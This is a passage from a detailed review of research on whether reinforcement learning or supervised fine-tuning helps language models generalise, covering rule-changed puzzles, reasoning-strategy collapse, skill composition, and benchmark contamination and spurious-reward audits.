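| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

Varying the rules raised success from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5, but it barely helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the change that Chu and colleagues had used. The likely reason is that values from 1 to 10 allow only 715 different sets of four numbers, so the 10,000 training examples probably included nearly all the solvable ones. If the jack counts as 5, then jack, 2, 3, 5 becomes 5, 2, 3, 5, which ordinary number cards also produce, so the model can substitute the value and recall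 a formula. Training could never have produced the set that results when the jack counts as 11.

The larger numbers aren't much harder, since models trained on worked reasoning lost only about ten points or less. So the models trained on bare answers had probably stored formulas for sets of numbers. To that extent, Chu and colleagues were right about SFT on bare answers, though much of the failure they measured came from models ignoring the prompt.

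The worked reasoning that made the difference came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each task by reinforcement learning, sampled 16 responses per question and kept the correct ones as SFT examples. Their result shows that a model can acquire a flexible procedure by imitation, but not that SFT would have produced the procedure without reinforcement learning at an earlier stage.

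Their comparison of the two methods is also imperfect. They reported the saved version of each model with the best average score across the tests, including those with changed rules, so all the scores may be somewhat too high. In Sokoban, reinforcement learning brought the Llama model to only 43% even under the original commands, while SFT on worked reasoning reached 99%, so that reinforcement learning run is weak evidence about what the method can do.

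### Recovering what SFT had lost

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tracked accuracy under the new card rule throughout training. In an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the new rule rose to 17.5% by the 140th of 1,100 saved versions and then declined. Over the same period, accuracy under the old rule kept improving and the loss on held-out examples of the old rule kept falling, so the usual checks for overfitting did not detect the decline.

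Reinforcement learning that started from later versions of the model raised accuracy under the new rule again, but never above the earlier peak. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Qwen model, in a navigation task, and in a task where they trained models to find the rank of a matrix and tested them on determinants. They conclude that reinforcement learning restores ability that SFT first built and then damaged. If so, some of the rise from 11.5% to 15.0% in Chu and colleagues' card game may have come from restoring lost ability.

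The peak of 17.5% is uncertain. The reported percentages fit a test of 234 hands, which would make the peak 41 correct hands, compared with 35 for the next version in the published list. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, and the reinforcement-learning results were not selected in a comparable way. The evidence that reinforcement learning never exceeds the peak is therefore weaker than the evidence that accuracy declined during SFT and partly recovered afterwards.

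Recovery also depended on where reinforcement learning started. The Llama model recovered only when training began from a version between about 420 and 1,200, which solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Outside that range, nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed, so there were few differences between them for reinforcement learning to use. Chu and colleagues had found the same limit in navigation, where reinforcement learning could not rescue a model whose step accuracy under the new rule had fallen below 1%.

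Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps because many hands have several solutions. When the jack counts as 10, the hand J, 2, 3, 5 can be solved by (J + 2) × (5 − 3) or by (J + 5 − 3) × 2. If the training example contains only the first formula, SFT makes the second less probable although it is equally correct, whereas a checker rewards both. This would explain why SFT makes a model rely on particular formulas and why rewarding correct results can reduce that reliance.

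They also looked for where the model's parameters had changed. A parameter matrix can be written as a set of directions with a strength for each. The strengths hardly changed during either kind of training, but the directions rotated. Restoring earlier directions recovered much of the Llama model's accuracy under the new rule. However, because the strengths hardly changed, restoring all the directions nearly restores the old matrix. The result therefore shows where the change occurred, but not why it harmed the model.

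### More examples and better-matched ones

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. Reinforcement learning typically samples several answers to each question, while SFT often uses only one. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, so their test changed the subject rather than a stated rule.

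Reinforcement learning with eight sampled answers per question raised the average score outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse. Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT set, first to match the number of correct answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, about 39,000, and then to match the total number of answers, about 138,000. The largest set included about 98,000 answers with wrong final results. When its answers were sampled from the model trained with reinforcement learning, SFT on this set reached 43.7.

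Hou and colleagues asked two language models to grade the steps in a sample of the wrong answers. One judged the steps entirely or mostly correct in 82% of cases, and the other in 91%. Imitating wrong answers could therefore still teach useful reasoning, which may explain why they help.

The source of the examples also mattered. With one answer per question, examples from the model's own reinforcement-learned version transferred better than examples from the larger Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two did better still. At the full size, Hou and colleagues report that a mixture with 10% from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and reinforcement learning effectively tied, at 42.6 and 42.5, while SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers alone scored 39.7.

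These results undermine the idea that SFT can only teach a model to memorise, but the best examples again came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues' experiment-tuning agent also needed both stages, but it started from examples written by its own untrained version.

Answer format may also explain some of the gap in Hou and colleagues' benchmarks. Three of the twelve benchmarks account for 95 of the roughly 120 points that reinforcement learning gained in total. One of the three is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1 there, far below what guessing would give. It probably failed to state its choice in the expected form, much as Lin and colleagues' models failed to use the stated commands.

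Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the training answers and found 138. A set with one answer per question covered 101 of them, and a set with eight covered 132. But they counted a method as covered only once it appeared 100 times, so a larger set would cover more methods even if their proportions stayed the same. Models trained on larger sets also used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them, which is more persuasive evidence.

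### A theorem about coverage

Hou and colleagues also proved a result about coverage in a much simplified model, a single attention layer that learns which words in a question to attend to. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each question can be solved by K methods. Each method has its own clue in the question and its own correct answer, and the model already knows which answer goes with which clue.
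- For each question, the SFT examples mostly use one common method, and the others are rare.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the exact total probability of the correct answers, so it doesn't depend on which answers the model happens to sample.
- Both kinds of training consist of a single large update.
- In the new test cases, a familiar question contains only one of its clues, so only one method works.

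Let p be the share of the SFT examples for a question that use the method needed in the test. The theorem states, for large K:

- if p is at least 1/log K, SFT's probability of error shrinks in proportion to 1/K³;
- if p is at most 1/K, SFT succeeds at most half the time;
- reinforcement learning's probability of error shrinks in proportion to 1/K³ whichever method is needed.

With K = 100, the upper threshold is about 22% and the lower one is 1%. A method that appears in 25% of the examples is well covered, one that appears in 0.5% is not, and the theorem gives no result for one that appears in 5%. Because the shares add up to 100%, at most four of the hundred methods can reach the upper threshold. SFT generalises to those methods, and adding more examples in the same proportions would not change which ones they are. The theorem is therefore better evidence that coverage matters than that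 a larger dataset is enough.

The theorem's result for reinforcement learning depends heavily on the third assumption, under which reinforcement learning spreads probability evenly over all the methods. Real training can reinforce only the answers the model samples, and in Si and colleagues' experiments with research ideas, training concentrated on two simple changes. Under the first assumption, neither kind of training discovers a new method, which fits the view that both mainly reweight strategies the model already has.

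### Rejecting a wrong answer

Better examples may not remove every disadvantage of SFT. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes one to the training objective. It divides a reasoning trace into attempts at a solution and decisions to accept an attempt or try again. An attempt may be hundreds of tokens long and a decision only a few. SFT sums its loss over tokens, so the attempts dominate what the model learns, whereas reinforcement learning applies the same reward to both.

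Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested it on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of up to nine digits. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples included reasoning traces with self-checks and corrections. With six-digit multipliers, reinforcement learning reached 90% accuracy and SFT reached 49%. With nine-digit multipliers, the scores were 34% and 0%, on 100 problems each.

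The reinforcement-learned model continued to reject about 40% to 60% of its wrong answers on the harder problems, while the SFT model rejected almost none. The effect on accuracy can be calculated. If s is the chance that an attempt is right, w is the chance of rejecting a wrong answer, and the model always accepts a right one, then

accuracy = s / (1 − (1 − s) × w)

When s is 0.2 and w is 0.5, accuracy is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. When w is 0, accuracy stays at 20%. The SFT model's first attempts also got worse faster, so poor checking explains only part of its collapse.

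These were harder instances of one task, and the rule did not change. Still, the finding fits Chu and colleagues' result that reinforcement learning transferred better when the model had more attempts. Hou and colleagues did not measure how often their models rejected wrong answers, so it is unknown whether a larger and better-matched set of examples would teach SFT models to reject them.

### Rules that the prompt leaves out

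In the card, navigation and Sokoban tests, the prompt always states the new rule. A model that succeeds has applied that rule where its old answer would be wrong, which is good evidence that it is not repeating a stored answer. These tests don't show whether the model could discover the rule itself. An agent that chooses experiments often faces that harder problem, because nobody can tell it in advance how the best settings have changed.

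A small change to the card game could test whether a model can discover a rule for itself. The prompt would omit the value of a jack, and the checker would report only whether a formula is right. For jack, 2, 3, 5, if the checker rejects (J + 2) × (5 − 3), the jack cannot be worth 10. If it then accepts J × 2 + 5 − 3, the jack must be worth 11, because 2J + 2 = 24. A model that had inferred this value would use 11 from its first attempt on later hands, whereas one that was trying formulas until one passed would need about as many attempts on the tenth hand as on the first.

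Such a test should use unusual values, because players commonly rank the jack, queen and king as 11, 12 and 13, and a model could guess those from its pretraining. Researchers could also test the model on the same hands with the values stated. A model that did well only when the values were stated would be able to do the arithmetic but not infer the rule.

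## Synthetic tasks in which the learned strategy can be seen

A checker for the card game accepts any formula that makes 24, whether the model recalled it, found it by chance or worked it out. To find out which method a model has learned, researchers invent tasks in which each method produces visibly different text, such as equations when the model solves the problem algebraically or a series of attempts when it guesses. The researchers also generate the training problems themselves, so they know what the model has practised and can hold back whole functions or problem sizes for the test.

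### Working backwards from an output

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) built such a task from functions that turn one string of digits into another. The prompt gives a function's code and an output, and the model must find several different inputs that produce that output. Most outputs have more than one possible input.

One of the functions replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, and the last digit with its distance from the first. Suppose the model is given the output 2222 and must find two inputs that produce it. Its reasoning trace can follow either of two general methods, or reasoning strategies.

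In derivation, the model works from the structure of the function. If the input is abcd, each digit must differ by 2 from the next, and d must differ by 2 from a. Suppose the model chooses a = 3. Then b can be 1 or 5, and it picks 5. Next, c can be 3 or 7, and it picks 3. Since a and c are both 3, d can be 1 or 5, which gives two answers, 3531 and 3535.

In enumeration, the model guesses a whole input and checks it. The guess 1234 gives 1113, and 2468 gives 2226, so both fail, and each failure rules out only one string. Of the 10,000 four-digit strings, 40 work, so random guessing would take about 250 tries per answer. Longer outputs require many more guesses, while derivation needs only one more short step for each added digit.

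| Output | Inputs that work | Random guesses per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four 2s | 40 | 250 |
| Six 2s | 112 | about 8,900 |
| Ten 2s | 976 | about 10 million |

Pang and Wang wrote 24 many-to-one functions, used 18 for training and held out 6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 50,000 problems. In each problem, the model had to find two inputs that produce a given output of four to six digits. Nearly all the reward depended on how many of the inputs were right. They then tested the model on five sets of 1,024 problems.

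| Test set | What differs from training |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | Only the functions, which are the six held-out ones |
| More answers | Also asks for three to six inputs |
| Longer outputs | Also has outputs of six to ten digits |
| Longer outputs and more answers | Both of these changes |
| Length change | Other new functions, whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs |

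The six held-out functions share building blocks with the training functions, such as comparing neighbouring digits. Pang and Wang deliberately made this set easy so that a high score would show that the model had learned the basic task.

### From derivation to guessing

The model scored about 90% on the in-distribution set, where 85% of its traces used derivation. It still scored above 80% when there were more answers to find. But on the three harder sets, fewer than half of its traces used derivation, and its accuracy on the length-change set was 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing digits until it ran out of tokens.

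Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. The model could derive answers and did so in training, so neither a lack of ability nor fooling the checker explains the failure. Testing only on new functions would have suggested that the model had learned to invert functions in general.

Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled the strategies and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 96 of 100 traces. Errors at that rate are too few to explain a drop from 85% to below 50%.

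Solutions to the length-change problems are fairly easy to derive. In one problem, the function adds the first and last digits to make a new first digit, drops the last digit, and replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5. The model must find three inputs that produce 424331344. It can copy 24331344 from the output as the middle of each input and choose two outer digits that add up to 4, which gives 0243313444, 1243313443 and 2243313442.

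This problem also has a longer output than any in training, asks for more inputs and uses division by 5, so the 6% can't be attributed to the change in length alone.

### Adding problems with one solution

To get the model to derive answers again, Pang and Wang replaced half of the training problems with one-solution problems, in which each output has exactly one possible input. One such function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0. Given the output 4721, the model subtracts 1 from each digit to get 3610, then reverses the result to get 0163. Guessing is very unlikely to work because only one of the 10,000 possible strings is correct.

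The table gives averages over three runs on the length-change set.

| Training problems | Accuracy | Traces using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Many-solution only | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half many-solution, half one-solution | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Both models had in-distribution accuracy of 91% to 92%. The improvement is surprising because one-solution problems look less like the test, which always asks for several inputs. Pang and Wang checked whether greater variety or harder training could explain it instead. Adding a second set of many-solution functions did not help, so variety alone was not the cause. The average reward in mixed training started lower but soon caught up, so the training was not clearly harder either.

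Choosing derivation more often seems to explain only part of the gain. If all the first model's right answers came from derivation, its derivations succeeded about 11% of the time. At that rate, using derivation in 93% of traces would have raised accuracy from 5.3% to about 10%, less than a third of the actual rise to 21.7%. The second model's derivations must therefore have succeeded at a higher rate, though most still failed.

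Training with other mixtures also shows that a model can use derivation more often and yet be less accurate. The more one-solution problems Pang and Wang included, the more often the model used derivation. But the model trained on three one-solution problems for every many-solution one was less accurate than the model trained on equal numbers of each.

On 128 problems where the models disagreed, the model with the most one-solution training made mistakes in carrying out its method 33% of the time, compared with 24% for the model trained on the equal mixture. The first model also gave too few inputs on 12% of the problems, probably because it had less practice at finding several.

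One of these problems keeps only the last digit of a running total of the input digits. Each output digit is the last digit of that total squared. For the output 119641, the totals can be 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1, which gives the input 102189. The model set up these conditions correctly and worked out the first few totals. It then wrote that it would solve the next ones "similarly" and gave the inputs 102864 and 926844. The first three digits of each are right, and the rest don't fit.

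### Bits per token

Pang and Wang explain the repair by how much each step of a trace narrows the search. The information needed to find an answer is

D = log₂(possible inputs / correct inputs)

For the output 2222, D is log₂(10,000 / 40), or about 8 bits. For a four-digit problem with one solution, it is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Working out that b must be 1 or 5 cuts ten options to two, which provides 2.3 bits, while rejecting one guess out of 10,000 provides about 0.00014 bits. Because trace length is limited, a harder problem requires more bits per token, which enumeration cannot supply.

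The reward covers only the final answer, but each step can be credited with the change it makes to the model's chance of eventually getting that answer right. This explains how training could favour one kind of step over another. If the chance is 0.2 at the start and an equation raises it to 0.5, the credit for that step is +0.3. Over a trace that ends in a right answer, the credits add up to 0.8, because the chance rises from 0.2 to 1.

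GRPO doesn't calculate these credits, since all the tokens in a trace share one advantage. But across many samples, a token that makes no difference appears in both good and bad traces, so its positive and negative advantages cancel. Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups of samples, the average GRPO update points in the same direction as one that uses the step-by-step credits. In a problem with only one solution, a blind guess rarely raises the chance of success, so derivation should gain a clearer advantage.

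The proof applies to any task with a checkable answer, but it covers only the problems used in training. The argument that a strategy favoured there will carry over to harder problems rests on experiments. In one, Pang and Wang cut the token limit from about 8,000 to 5,000. In another, they banned certain digits from certain positions, which left fewer correct inputs. Both changes led the model to use derivation more often on the harder sets, as the theory predicts, but neither matched the overall accuracy of the equal mixture.

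They also tried the idea on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, with a smaller model. With ordinary training, the success rate rose to 24% and then fell below 10%. When half of the training puzzles had to be solved in at most two moves more than the shortest solution, the rate rose steadily to about 30%. This suggests that stricter move limits can stabilise training, but the experiment did not test the model under a distribution shift.

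### When the model settles on a strategy

Pang and Wang also looked for signs of the strategy in the models' internal activations. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations at one point in a trace whether the whole trace would use derivation or enumeration. Some functions and test sets lead to more guessing than others, so a classifier given only the function and test set would score about 76%. They therefore counted only what the probe could predict beyond that.

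For the model trained only on many-solution problems, the probe beat this baseline before the model had written any reasoning. For the model trained on the equal mixture, the probe beat it only after the part of the trace that analyses the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model's strategy is set before it starts reasoning, while the second's is set after it analyses the problem.

The timing is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it. A model processes the whole prompt, including the function and the output, before it starts to write, so an early signal could reflect a choice based on the particular problem. The mixed model also used enumeration so rarely that the probe had few examples of it to learn from.

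The study's main results come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was hard for it but learnable. After similar training, Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% in-distribution, too low to study which strategy it had learned. Qwen3-4B reached 98% after 20 updates, which left little for further training to change. The collapse is therefore well documented for one model on one family of tasks, but how common it is elsewhere is not yet known.

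### Probabilities in causal graphs

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop reasoning on the training problems themselves. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with the probability of each variable given those that directly influence it. The models had to calculate a probability in answer to one of three kinds of query:

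- association, such as how likely rain is, given that the grass is wet;
- intervention, such as how likely rain is if someone wets the grass with a hose;
- counterfactual, such as whether the grass, which was in fact wet, would have been wet without the rain.

The actual problems used abstract variables instead of rain and grass. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 problems of one kind and tested them on all three kinds, always with new networks. They compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the final answers alone. An answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true probability.

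When training and test used the same kind of query, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on association and intervention queries for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. SFT did better for the smallest model and on counterfactual queries. When the test used a different kind of query from training, reinforcement learning did better for the two larger models. Its advantage was greatest on queries involving many variables, while SFT tended to do better on the simplest ones.

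The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward, because only the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning. On association and intervention queries, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned without further training than after SFT on answers alone. Much of the advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from a skill the model already had.

After reinforcement learning, the larger models also calculated probabilities one variable at a time more often, especially on difficult queries. In a chain of ten binary variables, each influencing the next, this method finds the probability of the last variable with two products at each of nine steps, whereas a single sum over every combination of the other nine has 512 terms of ten factors each. The larger models also made fewer errors in deriving formulas after training.

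The smallest model changed in the opposite direction. Before training it tried to calculate, but afterwards it mostly stated an answer without calculating. Its calculations had rarely succeeded. If calculating is right 2% of the time and guessing 5%, reinforcement learning will favour guessing, even though only calculating could improve with practice.

On counterfactual queries, Lu and colleagues found no model that tried the standard method, which uses one copy of the network for what happened and another for what would have happened. Explaining the method in the prompt made little difference to accuracy.

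### Controlling what the model saw in pretraining

Lu and colleagues could measure a model's starting ability but not trace its source. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled that source by pretraining small models from scratch. They pretrained each 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of invented arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

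They then trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. To check for new ability, they gave each model 128 attempts at every test problem and counted the problems it solved at least once (pass@128).

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training made the first attempt more reliable but did not increase the number solved within 128 attempts, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them. On longer problems, training did increase that number, provided the training problems were slightly beyond the pretrained range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. When the training problems were far too hard, the model had few successes to learn from.

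A second experiment changed the problems' setting but kept the arithmetic the same. The models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations about animals in zoos, but saw only two-operation problems about teachers in schools. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school problems in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

When the pretraining data contained almost no school problems, the model failed to transfer its skill, even though it practised on school problems during reinforcement learning. When school problems made up about 1% of the pretraining data, it transferred well, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is still 100 million tokens.

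Both results come from very small models trained only on arithmetic problems, so the 1% threshold may not apply to commercial models. But the results do suggest a reason why studies of reinforcement learning disagree. Tests within the range covered by pretraining will show greater reliability, while tests slightly outside it can show new ability.

### Combining functions the model already knows

Longer problems are often combinations of shorter ones, so a model might learn the parts separately and then have to learn how to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions on strings of letters to separate the two stages. Names such as func_16 gave no clue to what the functions did.

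Llama-3.1-8B first learned each function by SFT. In the second stage, it had to recall two functions and apply one to the output of the other. For example, if one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and the other reverses the string, "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". Yuan and colleagues used some of the functions in this stage and tested the model on combinations of the others.

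They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers and then imitates the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

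Reinforcement learning on pairs thus taught the model something about combining functions that it could apply to functions it had never combined before. It needed to practise on pairs, because practice on single functions barely helped it with combinations.

The skill weakened as the number of functions grew. If the model applied each function correctly 80% of the time, it would score 64% with two functions, 51% with three and 41% with four. The actual score with four was about 15%. Some functions make the string longer, which may make the later steps harder. Most of the remaining errors were in applying a single function, whereas the other models had mainly failed by ignoring one of the functions or misreading their order.

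Yuan and colleagues also tested transfer to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown, but some had learned its basic skills by SFT. A model with these skills scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the best model scored only about 6%. A model that had practised combining string functions without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

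Other studies have also found that practising skills separately is not enough to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills transfers only weakly to combined tasks. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but rarely solved problems that needed both.

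*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues' result. Its models solved chains of calculations in a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if SFT had included some two-part chains, even though the models could already do each part alone.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues' model was trained on problems that combined two parts, which it could sometimes solve from the start. A model that has never combined two parts will seldom solve a problem that chains three to five, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding about problems slightly beyond a model's range.

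How hard a combination is to learn depends on its shape as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by their structure. The skills models gained from reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers and to structures absent from training, but models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They remained weakest when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right must write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

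### Valid and invalid shortcuts

Pairs of functions reveal little about why reinforcement learning succeeds where imitating correct answers fails. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could examine this step by step in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* because their task is a small grammar in which a program can check every move. The model must reduce a string to a single letter by applying rules such as "replace ae with c" and "replace bc with a".

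The hardest strings take more single-rule steps than the token limit allows, so the model must learn to skip steps. With these two rules, it can validly replace bae with a in one move, since bae becomes bc and then a. A shortcut is invalid if no sequence of rules would produce the same replacement, but a trace that contains one can still end in the right letter. The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so it doesn't penalise invalid steps directly.

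With rejection fine-tuning, the model tried many shortcuts, most of them invalid. Under reinforcement learning, it first got better at individual rules, then accumulated valid shortcuts and reused them on new strings.

The difference arises because GRPO learns from failed attempts, while rejection fine-tuning discards them. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 1 of the 4 successes and 6 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning imitates the successes, including the one with the invalid step. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among failures (50%) than successes (25%).

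Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The shortcuts the model learned also worked with different variables and on one type of circuit that had never required them in training. This is unusually direct evidence of a reusable rule, although it comes from a domain where every valid step is precisely defined.

### Learning an algorithm from nothing

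In most of these studies, the base model could already solve some of the training problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a family of puzzles of which Qwen3-4B could not solve any, even with 128 attempts at each. The puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write programs in a language the researchers had invented. For example, a program might have to accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

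Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This alone left the share of fully correct programs below 0.01%, but it gave the model a better starting point. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all 100 held-out puzzles in this family.

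The model's perfect score on new puzzles shows that it was not reusing stored solutions to the training puzzles, but all the puzzles belong to one family. The method failed on a harder family, where partial credit rose a little but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles used similar ideas. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model well, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

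Sun and colleagues tested transfer more broadly with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on basic versions of six types of problem, such as rotating containers or gravity, and then changed the test in three ways.

| Change in the test | Programs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| None (basic problems) | 70–85% |
| Harder versions: easy, medium, hard | 50–75%, 15–50%, below 10% |
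| Two familiar features combined | 60–70% |
| A different kind of motion | near 0% |

The success with combined features contrasts with the failures in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can often handle two features by joining the code for each, while a mathematics problem that combines two skills may need a new line of reasoning to connect them.

The last row includes balls whose starting conditions make them repeat the same path forever. A model can solve such a problem by recognising the pattern, but its training never required it to look for one. *OMEGA* likewise found accuracy near zero on mathematics problems that required a new kind of solution.

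## Audits of benchmarks and of transfer to other subjects

Researchers who invent their own tasks know what a model has practised. But most claims about reinforcement learning rest on public benchmarks such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. These benchmarks have been online for years, often with solutions, so a model may have read them in pretraining, which researchers call contamination.

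Contamination can produce a gain even if reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 questions but gives them only 50% of the time, because it sometimes rambles or uses the wrong format. Training that raises this rate to 95% adds 18 points to the score, although the model can't solve any new problems. This can happen even if the training data doesn't include the 40 questions, because training only has to make the model's favoured outputs more frequent.

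The table shows how three checks bear on where a gain came from.

| Source of the gain | Model completes the question from its opening words | Gain on newly written problems | Gain under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Yes | No | Possible |
| A habit from pretraining that becomes more frequent | No | Yes, where the habit helps | Possible |
| A skill learned from the reward | No | Yes | No |

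Like other held-out tests, none of these checks separates a principle from a shortcut that works throughout one kind of problem.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, but replaced the usual check on its answers with progressively worse reward signals. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

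| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from the wrong-answer and random rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of coin-flip rewards to clipping in GRPO. Random advantages average zero, so their effects should otherwise cancel. With a clip range of 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6, after which training can lower its probability but not raise it. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The model therefore drifts towards what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues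 turned clipping off, their main runs showed no gain from random rewards, although performance in repeats with other random seeds rose or fell by chance.

One of these likely behaviours, writing Python code, was useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 65% of the model's answers contained code, which it could not run, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28% of the time. (A table in the paper gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more.

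A prompt could produce much of the same gain without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This explains much of the difference between model families, since random rewards can amplify a habit but help only if the model already has a useful one.

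Code explains only part of the gains. Shao and colleagues also tested versions of the rewards that gave no credit to answers containing Python. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced as large a gain on MATH-500 as before.

Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a yearly competition, are also consistent with recall. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect better capability.

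### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models the first part of a benchmark question and letting them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

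The table gives results when the models saw the first 60% of each question. LiveMathBench is a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: exact rest of the question | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: exact rest of the question | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer | 2% | 1% |

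A model that can reproduce half of a benchmark word for word was very likely trained on it. But this doesn't prove that contamination caused the gain, since a model may have memorised a question and still have to work out the answer.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems that cannot have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with a set number of steps, 700 for training and 300 for testing. The answers have long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. They used partial credit instead:

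reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / size of the correct answer, 1)

If the correct answer is 100, a response of 100.4 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.002, or about 0.80, and a response of 110 earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.45.

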